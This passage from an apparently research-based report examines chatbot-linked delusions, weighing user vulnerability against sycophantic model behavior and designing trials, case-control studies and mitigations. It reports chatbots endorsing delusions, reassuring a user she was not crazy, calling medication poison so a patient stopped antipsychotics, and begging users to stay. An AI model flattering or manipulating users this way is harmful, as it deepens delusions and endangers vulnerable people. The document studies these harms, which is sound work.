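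The logs came without official diagnoses, so researchers can't compare people with and without a psychiatric history either. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and scientists at Stanford plan to address this by studying patients' chat logs alongside their medical histories. They would still need to compare those patients with users who are not ill.

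### Case reports

A careful case report can reveal a vulnerability that a chat log or a news story leaves out. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic. She had worked with language models and understood how they work. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him, but it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became convinced, it assured her that she was not crazy, and hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

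Ms. A had no history of psychosis, but her doctors found several possible contributors besides the chatbot. She had depression and anxiety, took a prescribed stimulant for attention deficit disorder, had barely slept for days, was grieving, and described a lifelong tendency to magical thinking.

She recovered on antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep on a trip. By then ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions returned largely without its encouragement. The relapse suggests that she could become psychotic without a sycophantic chatbot, and Pierre and colleagues accept that it supports the view that AI's role was coincidental. But GPT-4o may still have contributed to the first episode, because she was more vulnerable at the time of the relapse, having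 recently had a psychotic episode and stopped treatment.

Some cases show more directly how the same reply can be worse for a vulnerable person. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarizes the case of a 19-year-old in his first psychotic episode who made a chatbot called Noah his main confidant. Noah supported his fear of medication, telling him that "all chemicals are poisons", and he stopped taking his antipsychotics. His doctors at first thought the drugs weren't working. He improved after they switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him rebuild contact with people. The same remark might not harm a healthy user, who has no treatment to give up. This is an interaction between the chatbot's reply and the patient's need for treatment, and it doesn't require him to be more gullible than other people.

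In another of their cases, by contrast, a 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history replaced his table salt with a bromide compound after consulting a chatbot, and the resulting poisoning made him paranoid. Bromide can poison anyone who takes enough of it. For this kind of harm, a psychiatric predisposition may matter little, and the main question is who trusts the advice.

### Who gets into the collections

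Abesadze and colleagues analyzed 35 publications, which they describe as reported instances. These include opinion articles as well as the Danish records, the 19 chat logs and a review of 36 cases from the media. Such collections can also count the same person more than once, since some people in Moore and colleagues' study had already appeared in news stories.

Journalists and psychiatrists also see different people. A healthy accountant who becomes delusional while using a chatbot is more newsworthy than a man with schizophrenia who adds ChatGPT to his delusions, whose case usually goes unreported unless something terrible happens. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues took 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025. Such a collection will tend to overrepresent people who were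 apparently well, whereas hospitals will tend to see too few of them, because people whose delusions fade when they close the app may never need a psychiatrist. This could partly explain why the best-known press cases involve people without a psychiatric history, while the Vanderbilt raters found only three catalysts.

News stories can also leave out medical facts, such as a family history of schizophrenia, Torous told Harvard. After reading the press reports, he had expected a wave of patients, but it never came. People join the Human Line Project because they already believe that AI harmed them, so it will miss those who still believe their delusion and those who blame their illness instead.

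Hindsight affects the evidence for both user vulnerability and model behavior. Once someone has become psychotic, relatives and doctors search the past for warning signs and usually find some. Pierre and colleagues list possible hidden factors, including lack of sleep, recent stress, caffeine, cannabis, belief in the paranormal, a weakness for profound-sounding nonsense and a willingness to indulge in fantasy. Any of these might matter. But if there were ten such factors, each present in one person in ten and independent of the others, 65% of people would have at least one. Finding one in a patient therefore proves little unless researchers search just as hard among users who stayed well. Finding a flattering sentence in a log of 20,000 messages also proves little without that comparison.

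Even so, cases like those of Ms. A and Østergaard's student strongly suggest that people with no previous psychotic illness can also come to harm. Vulnerability may still have played a part in these cases, since a predisposition can go unnoticed.

Cases in people with no vulnerability do not support the additive model either. Such cases would be common even if the two causes interacted strongly, because most users are not vulnerable. In the invented table, harmful behavior adds ten times as much risk for a vulnerable user as for anyone else. Even so, if 10% of users were vulnerable and every chatbot behaved harmfully, nearly half of the roughly 11 cases per 100,000 users would be in people with no vulnerability.

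## Which studies could tell the two models apart?

A study can separate the additive from the interactive model only if the two predict different results. The table below gives their predictions for three kinds of study. In the trial, researchers randomly assign people a well-behaved or a harmful chatbot. In the model change, a company's update makes a chatbot more sycophantic for everyone. The case series is a set of cases in which people came to harm. "Added risk" means the increase in absolute risk, as in the table of four invented risks.

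| Hypothesis | Trial | Model change | Case series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user matters | No added risk in either group | Same number of cases, though delusions may have new themes | More vulnerable people than among all users; replies like those that equally vulnerable users received |
| Only the model matters | Same added risk in both groups, which are equally at risk with the same chatbot | Same rise per 100,000 in both groups | More harmful replies than among all users, but no more vulnerable people |
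| Additive | Same added risk in both groups, but the vulnerable group is at higher risk with either chatbot | Same rise per 100,000 in both groups | More of both, but seldom together |
| Interactive | More added risk in the vulnerable group | Larger rise among vulnerable users | More of both, and more often together |
| Additive with exposure correlation | Same added risk if both groups receive the same replies; more in the vulnerable group if the chatbot adapts to the user | Larger rise among vulnerable users | More of both, and more often together |

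The last two rows differ only in the trial. Researchers can tell those two hypotheses apart only if they control, or at least record, the replies users receive.

### A trial that recruits by vulnerability

A factorial trial tests every combination of two or more factors. Here the factors are the chatbot's behavior, which researchers can assign at random, and the participants' vulnerability, which they mostly can't. They would recruit a vulnerable group and a comparison group, then randomly assign half of each to a sycophantic chatbot and half to a neutral one that a company could plausibly release. The effect of sycophancy in the vulnerable group minus its effect in the comparison group measures effect modification. A more ambitious trial could recruit people who sleep badly and also randomly offer half of them treatment for insomnia. That would test causal interaction, because both factors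 would be randomly assigned.

To separate sensitivity from exposure correlation, the trial needs a scripted part and a free part. In the scripted part, everyone works on the same task, such as Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, and receives the same prewritten replies. In the free part, participants talk to their chatbot about their own concerns. If vulnerable participants react more strongly to identical replies, they are more sensitive. If they fare worse only in free conversation, the chatbot probably treated them differently, and the transcripts would show how. A time limit would keep heavier use from adding to the difference.

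Researchers also need to check that both groups notice the sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In its experiment, users' overall ratings of the more and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large gap. But a lonely participant might mistake flattery for kindness and give the chatbot a low sycophancy rating, so researchers should code the transcripts for sycophancy as well.

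Like the earlier trials, this one would measure mild changes that may lead to a delusion, such as changes in how firmly participants believe a harmless false idea, whether they are willing to check it with someone else, and how much they sleep. The trial would exclude anyone who is currently psychotic, manic or suicidal, and its chatbot would be no more sycophantic than products already on sale. A participant who barely slept for several nights or mentioned suicide would stop using the chatbot and see a clinician. An independent committee would compare the groups on dates set in advance and end the trial if the sycophantic chatbot was making vulnerable participants worse.

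These stopping rules can distort the result if researchers leave out the people who stopped early, because those are the participants whom the chatbot affected most. Without them, the two groups will look more alike than they are. Researchers should keep measuring those people and include them in the analysis.

Before the trial starts, researchers should also name one vulnerability, the main outcome and the scale on which they will test for an interaction. If they test ten unrelated traits at the usual 5% significance level, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one interaction that isn't real. If they don't name the scale, they could pick whichever one shows an interaction. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as refusing to check the false idea, the main test should compare absolute differences, with ratios reported alongside. If the outcome is a rating, it needs enough range that scores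 don't bunch at either end.

### How many participants it needs

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and researchers split N participants equally between two chatbots. The difference between the two average scores then has a standard error of √(4/N). For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level (80% power), the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations therefore requires 4 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 784 people, or about 790 after correcting for having to estimate the standard deviation from the data.

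Comparing the effects in two groups takes more participants, because the difference between two estimates includes the uncertainty of both. If a share p of the N participants is vulnerable, the squared standard errors of the two effects are 4/(pN) and 4/((1 − p)N), which add up to 4/(Np(1 − p)). Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two effects therefore takes 784 / (p(1 − p)) participants.

| Share of participants who are vulnerable | Participants needed | Vulnerable participants among them |
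|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,100 | 1,570 |
| 28% | 3,900 | 1,090 |
| 10% | 8,700 | 870 |
| 5% | 16,500 | 830 |

Even with equal groups, the trial needs four times as many people as one that tests only for an average effect. If the difference were 0.1 rather than 0.2, all these sample sizes would be four times as large.

If 5% of the population is vulnerable and researchers recruit at random, about 15,700 of the 16,500 participants won't be vulnerable. Researchers will be able to estimate the effect on them very precisely, but the comparison with vulnerable participants will still be uncertain because there are so few of those. Oversampling, or recruiting vulnerable people until they make up about half the trial, is much more efficient. To find 1,570 of them, researchers would have to screen about 31,000 people, but a short questionnaire costs far less than weeks in a trial. They would then have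 to weight the results to estimate the average effect in the whole population.

A looser definition of vulnerability makes recruitment easier but can hide the effect. Suppose researchers used a cutoff as broad as Buck and Maheux's, which 28% of young adults met. If sycophancy had an extra effect of 0.2 on only one in five of the people above the cutoff, the average difference between the groups would shrink to 0.04, and even a trial with equal groups would need about 78,000 participants. A clinical interview after the questionnaire would help avoid this.

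### What mild outcomes can't show

A trial that counted delusions directly would be enormous and unethical. With the four invented risks, researchers would need to follow about 213,000 people for a year, about 53,000 in each of the four groups, to detect the excess of 36 cases per 100,000 with 80% power. The harmful chatbot would cause about 23 cases of delusion among the participants.

A trial with milder outcomes can show whether vulnerable people respond more strongly, but not how many severe cases would follow. In the threshold model, if both groups shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would show no interaction, but the risk of disorder would rise by 0.12 percentage points among people who aren't vulnerable and by 1.3 points among those who are.

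This calculation also assumes that the mild outcome measures liability to the disorder, which nobody has established. Stubbornness about a number puzzle, for example, may have little to do with psychosis. A chatbot might also cause harm through a process that takes longer than the trial, such as months of withdrawal from friends. Researchers could follow participants for years to see whether those whose scores changed most were more likely to fall ill, but very few participants would.

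Studies can also take chatbots away from people who already use them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Two weeks after the longer break ended, the difference was 0.16. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing.

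A deactivation trial could recruit vulnerable users without giving anyone a worse chatbot. Zhao and colleagues looked instead at past use and found that people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more, while daily time with AI made no difference. The result also suggests that chatbot use can affect loneliness, itself a vulnerability, so researchers should measure vulnerability before they change anyone's use. But a deactivation trial tests the effect of use, not of model behavior.

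### Model changes as natural experiments

When a company updates a chatbot, millions of people receive different replies without choosing them. Researchers can treat the update as a natural experiment and compare the change in cases per 100,000 among people already known to be vulnerable with the change among everyone else. In the invented example, the yearly rate would rise by 40 among vulnerable users and by 4 among others if vulnerability and model behavior interact, but by 4 in both groups if they add up.

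The GPT-4o update of April 2025 seems ideal for telling the two models apart because the sycophancy arrived and left suddenly, but the gap between restoring the old version for free and paying users was far too short to serve as a comparison. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Late on April 27 it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on April 28 it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old version back first and paying users were due to follow later on April 29.

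Five days is also too short to study most harms. At the invented rates, with one user in ten vulnerable, five days of harmful behavior would add about one case per million users, or 0.2 cases in a hospital system with 200,000 patients. Delusions can take weeks to develop, as they did in Østergaard's patient, so some cases would appear after the old version had returned. Alexander Taylor's crisis began before the update and Eugene Torres's came after its withdrawal, so neither case fits the dates well.

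OpenAI probably has better data from before the release, when it gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test. Such tests compare two versions of a product, normally by assigning users at random. OpenAI says the test tracked ratings, preferences and usage. If the company had also measured changes in sleep or belief, and had known beforehand which users were vulnerable, it could have run much of the factorial trial described above.

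Comparing the weeks before and after April 24 would also not show the difference between a harmless model and a harmful one. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy or companionship began to rise soon after GPT-4o first appeared in May 2024, almost a year before the update. But their statistical model allowed trends to change only on the dates of major releases, so it could attribute a change with some other cause to the nearest release. They don't present the analysis as proof of causation.

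OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 lasted longer and affected users unequally. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that a backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users. Researchers could compare how free and paying users changed over the same months, which would remove any constant difference between the two groups. But paying users who fought to keep GPT-4o may have been more attached to it before the replacement, and may already have been changing differently.

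Losing a familiar model can itself cause distress, so a rise in distress after a company withdraws a sycophantic model does not show that the model had been good for people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) lists 30 occasions when a company altered or removed an AI that people used for companionship, including the GPT-4o update and the model's later withdrawal. For the 19 with enough data, it compares Reddit posts from the 90 days before with those from the 14 days after. The odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%, though the second estimate is less certain. The rise in suicidal expression was larger when the change removed something that had sustained the relationship.

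Do and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on vulnerability, but this is weak evidence against the interactive model. They classified events rather than people, counting an event as high in vulnerability if it directly affected a group such as children. Most events also had to draw visible complaints from users to be included, so the sample leaves out changes that drew none.

Bans create natural experiments too, but people get around them. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass censorship rose. A comparison of mental health in Italy and its neighbors would understate any effect of ChatGPT, since many Italians kept using it.

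Without a sudden change, researchers have to compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users on their earlier behavior and found that language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased among those who took up companion chatbots. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a survey of American adults as if it were a randomized trial and found no link between AI use and later depressive symptoms. It also searched for groups in which the effect differed and found no significant evidence of any (p = 0.81), but it doesn't rule out harm to vulnerable people. Neither study measured what the AI told people.

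### Comparing a person with themselves

Researchers can use chat logs to compare one person at two times, a design called a case-crossover study. They might compare a user's conversations in the week before a psychotic episode with those from a week two months earlier. Suppose that, among 100 people, 30 encountered heavy sycophancy only in the later week and 10 only in the earlier one. The odds ratio is then 30 / 10 = 3, and the 60 people whose two weeks were alike don't affect it. Genes and childhood trauma can't explain the result, because they were the same in both weeks.

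To test for interaction, researchers would calculate this ratio separately for vulnerable people and others. The same ratio in both groups, such as 3, would mean no interaction on the multiplicative scale. To convert the ratios to absolute risks, researchers would need each group's baseline risk from another source. The method is better suited to temporary vulnerabilities such as bad sleep, since it can show whether bad sleep and sycophancy occurred together before an episode more often than their separate effects would predict.

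Its main weakness is that people who are becoming ill write differently, and Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots respond strongly to what users write. Conversations also tend to grow longer, and long ones get worse replies, so the later week may look worse even in people who stay well. Researchers can measure this drift in the logs of unharmed users and subtract it.

These studies also need a date of onset. A suicide attempt or hospital admission has one, but a delusion may develop gradually. Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may turn a mild odd belief into a clinical delusion by making the person more preoccupied with it and more convinced of it. A study should therefore record both when the idea first appeared and when it took over the person's life. If it uses only the second date, it may count chatbot replies to an existing delusion as its cause.

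### Comparing harmed and unharmed users

A case-control study would recruit people who developed delusions while using a chatbot, and would match each of them with several people who used the same product in the same month and stayed well. Everyone would donate complete chat logs and answer the same questions about their psychiatric history, sleep, drug use and loneliness. Researchers would record hours of use but not match people on them, because matching would hide any harm that a chatbot does by keeping people talking. They would code the chatbot's replies up to the onset of illness, or up to the same date for the unharmed users, without knowing who had fallen ill.

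Nobody could read so many messages by hand. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a study from Microsoft, built software to detect eight behaviors in a chatbot's replies:

- claiming to be conscious
- claiming human experiences, such as a childhood
- claiming a physical body
- claiming emotions
- asking the user to stay or return for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than human company
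- promising to agree whatever the evidence
- helping the user invade someone's privacy

In the most accurate version, a program that uses little compute picks out suspicious replies and a language model checks them. On replies that a person had labeled, 86% of this version's detections were right, and it found 76% of the behaviors present (both figures are averages across the eight behaviors).

The software analyzes only the chatbot's words, so a user's symptoms can't be counted as bad model behavior. Researchers would measure vulnerability separately, in the interview. The software also shows patterns over time. In conversations from *DelusionEval*, after a reply in which the chatbot asked the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, another such reply was about seven times as likely as usual on the next turn.

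Akpinar and colleagues measure risk, and they write that a separate study must establish which patterns predict harm. Their own data can't establish this. The software flagged 14.9% of replies in *DelusionEval* and only 1.5% in a random sample of English conversations from WildChat, a large collection of ordinary chats. But the *DelusionEval* conversations were chosen because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, and the WildChat users were talking to the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

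The list also leaves out endorsing a particular false belief. A study could measure this using some of the 16 behaviors that Moore and colleagues coded, which include endorsing a delusion and attributing grand significance to the user's ideas. Their automated judge matched human labels 78% of the time. Labeling errors usually make a real difference between harmed and unharmed users look smaller, but they can also create a false one. For instance, when Microsoft's researchers tested a language model on conversations with Replika, it often flagged the chatbot for claiming to have a body when the claims seem to have been stage directions in role-play. If harmed users did more role-play, such errors would make their chatbots look worse than they were.

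If researchers measured vulnerability and replies in both groups, they could estimate the separate and joint odds ratios and use them to calculate RERI. They could also use the coded replies to check whether vulnerable users had received worse replies.

### Using cases alone

A case-only study tests for interaction using only logs from harmed users, which are easier to collect than logs from comparable people who were not harmed. The table applies the four invented risks to 10 million users, assuming that 10% are vulnerable and that 20% of both vulnerable and non-vulnerable users encounter harmful model behavior.

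| Invented number of cases | Model behaves well | Model behaves harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| User is not vulnerable | 144 | 108 |
| User is vulnerable | 160 | 120 |

Among these cases, the odds ratio between vulnerability and harmful model behavior is (120 × 144) / (160 × 108) = 1. If the risks were additive, the bottom-right number would be 48 and the odds ratio would be 0.4. The shares of users who are vulnerable or encounter harmful behavior cancel out, so the odds ratio equals the joint risk ratio divided by the product of the separate risk ratios. This is 30 / (10 × 3) = 1 if the risks multiply and 12 / (10 × 3) = 0.4 if they add.

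VanderWeele and Knol illustrate the method with 106 lung cancer patients who had never smoked. Among those exposed to other people's smoke, 37 lacked the gene GSTM1 and 14 had it. Among the rest, 27 lacked it and 28 had it. The odds ratio between passive smoking and the missing gene is about 2.7, which is evidence that the two interact even on the multiplicative scale. When its assumptions hold, the method is more precise than an ordinary case-control analysis.

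If vulnerability and harmful model behavior both raise the risk, additive effects always give an odds ratio below 1, so a result of 1 or more supports the interactive model. A result below 1 is ambiguous because the value that marks additivity depends on the risk ratios for vulnerability alone (V) and harmful behavior alone (M), which a study that includes only cases can't estimate. That value is (V + M − 1) / (V × M), which is 0.4 when V is 10 and M is 3, but 0.67 when V is 3 and M is 2.

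The larger problem is that the method assumes vulnerable users are no more likely than others to encounter harmful behavior. This kind of assumption is plausible when the vulnerability is a gene and the exposure is secondhand smoke, but not for chatbots. In Buck and Maheux's survey, people at elevated psychosis risk had 2.56 times the odds of using chatbots several times a day. If the same ratio held between vulnerability and harmful behavior, the study's odds ratio would be 2.56 times too high. Even if the two risks only multiplied, the study would find an odds ratio of 2.56 instead of 1, and a researcher would wrongly report an interaction on the multiplicative scale.

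Additive risks would give 2.56 × 0.4, or about 1.02. A researcher who assumed independence would conclude that the risks multiply and take this as strong support for the interactive model, even though the additive model was true. To correct for this, the researcher needs to know how often, in general, vulnerable users and other users encounter harmful behavior, which requires data on people who came to no harm.

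### What an incident report should record

Existing reports often lack the facts that these designs need. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 accounts from harmed users and people who knew them. Only 64 gave the length of use, with a median of 12 months. About 32% mentioned earlier mental illness, but in the other accounts the user may have had none or nobody may have asked. Even with complete logs, Moore and colleagues could not identify the model used by nine of their 19 participants.

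A model's name also isn't enough to identify its behavior, which can differ by date and by how people access the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of ChatGPT-5 through its API, the interface that other software uses to call a model. In August 2025 the model showed about ten times as many harmful behaviors as good ones, and in October roughly the reverse. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic about moral questions in 45% of replies in the ordinary chat window but 20% through the API. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 43% in the chat window and 82% through the API.

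| Field | What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Product, version, dates, app or API, memory settings and custom instructions | Linking cases to updates and withdrawals |
| Coded replies | Harmful and helpful replies before onset, coded from the full log rather than from selected excerpts | Comparing what vulnerable and other users received |
| Length of use | Date of first use, hours per day and any sudden increase | Separating heavier use from worse replies |
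| Symptom onset | Date of the first odd belief, of lost sleep and of the crisis, with the source of each date | Checking whether the replies or the symptoms came first |
| Prior history | Diagnoses, family history, medication, drugs, sleep and recent losses, with "no" kept apart from "not asked" | Sorting users by vulnerability |
| Comparable unharmed users | The same information from people who used the same version in the same weeks | Estimating the separate and joint effects |

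Someone who reports a delusion can't tell investigators how the same version of the model treated users who stayed well, but the company can. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and MIT used software to classify more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A company could use the same methods each month on a random sample of consenting users, so that investigators would have this comparison whenever someone reported a delusion.

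## Where should mitigation go under each model?

Suppose a chatbot behaves harmfully toward all of its million users, 5% of whom are vulnerable. At the invented risks, the 50,000 vulnerable users would have 30 cases of delusion a year (60 per 100,000), and the other 950,000 would have 57 (6 per 100,000). The developer could fix the model for everyone, or only for vulnerable users if it could identify them perfectly. In each sum below, the first number is for vulnerable users.

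| Invented cases a year | If the causes interact | If the causes add up |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the harmful model | 30 + 57 = 87 | 12 + 57 = 69 |
| Cases that a fix for everyone prevents | 20 + 38 = 58 | 2 + 38 = 40 |
| Cases that a fix for vulnerable users prevents | 20 | 2 |

If the causes interact, the fix prevents one case for every 2,500 vulnerable users and one for every 25,000 others, so it is ten times as effective per person in the vulnerable group. Applying it to everyone still prevents almost three times as many cases as applying it only to vulnerable users, because other users outnumber them by 19 to 1. If the causes add up, vulnerable users benefit no more than anyone else, so limiting the fix to them covers 5% of users and achieves 5% of the possible benefit.

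Evidence for the interactive model would therefore not be enough to justify protecting only vulnerable users.

### Many people at small risk

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this pattern in 1985 in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*. He compared a high-risk strategy, which finds and protects the people most likely to fall ill, with a population strategy, which reduces a cause of illness for everyone. In one of his examples, Down syndrome, women aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk of having an affected child but accounted for only 13% of affected births. Women under 30 accounted for about half, even though their individual risk was very low.

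Rose also warned that comparing individuals can hide a cause they all share. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, lung cancer patients would differ from healthy people only in their susceptibility, and researchers would conclude that the disease was genetic. Similarly, if every popular chatbot were equally sycophantic, harmed users would differ from other users mainly in their vulnerability, even if better model behavior would have prevented most of the harm.

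The population strategy may do a lot of good overall but very little for each person, so a small side effect can outweigh the benefit. Suppose the safer model harms one user in 20,000, for example by dismissing someone the old model would have helped through a bad night. If the causes interact, the general fix prevents 58 cases and causes 50. Fixing the model only for vulnerable users prevents 20 and causes two or three, which is a larger net benefit. If the causes add up, both policies do slightly more harm than good.

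### When targeting does better

The balance also depends on how many users are vulnerable, how much the model harms everyone else, and how well the developer can tell the two groups apart. The table shows the effect of changing each factor separately in the version where the causes interact.

| Change to the example | Cases a general fix prevents | Cases a targeted fix prevents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 20 |
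| 28% of users are vulnerable instead of 5% | 141 | 112 |
| Harmful behavior adds 0.4 cases per 100,000 other users instead of 4 | 24 | 20 |
| The developer finds half of the vulnerable users and flags nobody else | 58 | 10 |
| The developer finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of other users | 58 | 20 |
| The general fix removes only a third of the model's effect | 19 | 20 |

The 28% figure comes from Buck and Maheux's survey of young adults. A group that broad would include many people whose risk is well below 60 per 100,000, so targeting it would probably achieve less than the table suggests. If harmful behavior had no effect on other users, as Meehl's strict theory implies for psychosis, the two policies would prevent the same number of cases, and the general fix would change the chatbot for 950,000 people without benefiting them.

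The detector that finds 80% of vulnerable users misses four preventable cases, but it makes up for them because the 95,000 people it wrongly flags also get a safer chatbot. However, 135,000 people, seven in ten of whom are not vulnerable, now have an altered chatbot, instead of 50,000.

If vulnerable users fare worse because they get worse replies, a developer may not need to identify them. In an earlier invented example, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 40% of vulnerable users' conversations and 4% of other people's. Lowering the first figure to 4% would prevent 18 of the 20 cases of harm among vulnerable users and change nothing for the other 950,000 users. A chatbot that stopped giving in to insistent or distressed users might achieve much of this reduction.

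### Less sycophancy for every user

Developers have shown they can reduce sycophancy, and GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion in *DelusionEval*, but nobody has yet shown that fewer people fall ill as a result. In trials with ordinary adults, the difference between a sycophantic and a neutral chatbot was small.

The bot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation could mislead users without inventing evidence, by choosing which true facts to present. A less sycophantic chatbot therefore has to stop inventing evidence for the user's view and also volunteer evidence against it.

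*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), suggests requiring a default model with limited sycophancy and no emulated empathy. Adults who want a warmer or romantic version could create an account and switch it on. This respects people's preferences, but those who switch it on may be the ones most at risk. In the interactive example, if 100,000 people chose the old model and all 50,000 vulnerable users were among them, the new default would prevent 36 cases instead of 58, and none of those 36 would be in vulnerable users.

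Reducing sycophancy has drawbacks too. JCOTS notes that people may find a chatbot less judgmental than other people, which gives them room to reflect. Research reviewed in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) suggests that abrupt refusals and overly restrictive safety behavior can themselves cause distress. Users' anger at losing GPT-4o shows that many people value a warm model. A developer could reduce these drawbacks by making the change gradually and keeping the chatbot's tone kind when it disagrees.

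### Recognizing risky conversations

A company can look for dangerous conversations instead of changing every conversation. In September 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would soon pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that reasons before it replies. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company was also building tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It planned to let adult users name a trusted contact, who would receive a notification if the user might need support.

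This approach can reach people like Eugene Torres, who had no diagnosis but whose messages became alarming. Acting early may have some lasting effect, since a single safer reply in SIM-VAIL slightly improved the chatbot's later replies. But a person who is becoming grandiose may sound happy and energetic, so a system that looks for distress could miss them.

Most alarms will be false if the condition is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of severe distress. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 distressed people per million users and about 10,000 others, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the next reply more careful, although even that might annoy a novelist writing about a conscious machine. It is much harder to accept if an alarm sends a message to the user's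 family.

Detection also means analyzing people's private conversations and perhaps storing a guess about their mental health. Users who know this may confide less, and someone the software wrongly labels psychotic may feel insulted or frightened. The label could also make the chatbot worse, since most models Li and colleagues tested were more sycophantic toward distressed users. So the system that assesses the user should probably not pass its assessment to the chatbot unless the developer has tested how the chatbot responds to it.

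A company can avoid some of these problems by monitoring the chatbot's replies instead of the user. Software like Akpinar and colleagues' can detect when a chatbot claims to be conscious or begs a user to stay, without assessing the user. But it still has to process private conversations, and it will miss a reply that is harmless to most people but dangerous to a particular person.

### Age as a stand-in for vulnerability

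Lawmakers have mostly chosen to protect minors. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, and JCOTS counts ten bills with specific provisions for minors. Congress had passed none, though the House had approved a bill that would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and, after three hours, a reminder to take a break.

California's governor signed the most detailed of these laws, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. It limits how long minors may use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents to a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported it. Only a parent can change the default time limits and restrictions on the chatbot's memory, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Companies are also liable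 if they don't take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, including excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from friends and family. From July 2027, companies must assess the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, according to the official digest published by CalMatters (2026). Independent auditors will check whether companies comply, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue.

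New York went further in regulating what a chatbot may say. On October 28, 2026, the governor signed a law that bars companion chatbots from using a dozen features with anyone under 18, starting January 1, 2027. These include flattery and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories are vague, which makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from forbidden behavior. Companies may respond by making their chatbots colder than the law requires.

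These laws combine the two strategies by changing model behavior only for a group that lawmakers consider vulnerable. Age is easier to establish than a predisposition to psychosis, but it is a poor proxy for it. Torres, Alexander Taylor and Ms. A were all adults, so these rules for minors would not have covered them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 62.5% of mental disorders begin before the age of 25, a period of risk that extends well past 18. JCOTS found documented harm in both adults and minors, but considers the evidence on minors limited.

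Age limits also affect adults' privacy, because a company has to check everyone's age to find the children. New York requires providers to use several methods, including at least one that does not rely on government identification, and to delete the age data afterward, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. A company that applied the ban on flattery to all users would not need an age check for that rule.

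Alerts to parents could save the life of a teenager whose family doesn't know anything is wrong. But some teenagers turn to a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents, or because a parent is the problem, and they may stop asking for help if they expect an alert.

### Crisis referral and breaks

Crisis referral does not require knowing who is predisposed to illness. California's SB 243, from 2025, required companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal content, and many states have copied it. These protocols act late, after a person has mentioned suicide or self-harm, and chatbots follow them unevenly. JCOTS cites a study of simulated or real adolescent mental health emergencies in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots only 22.2%.

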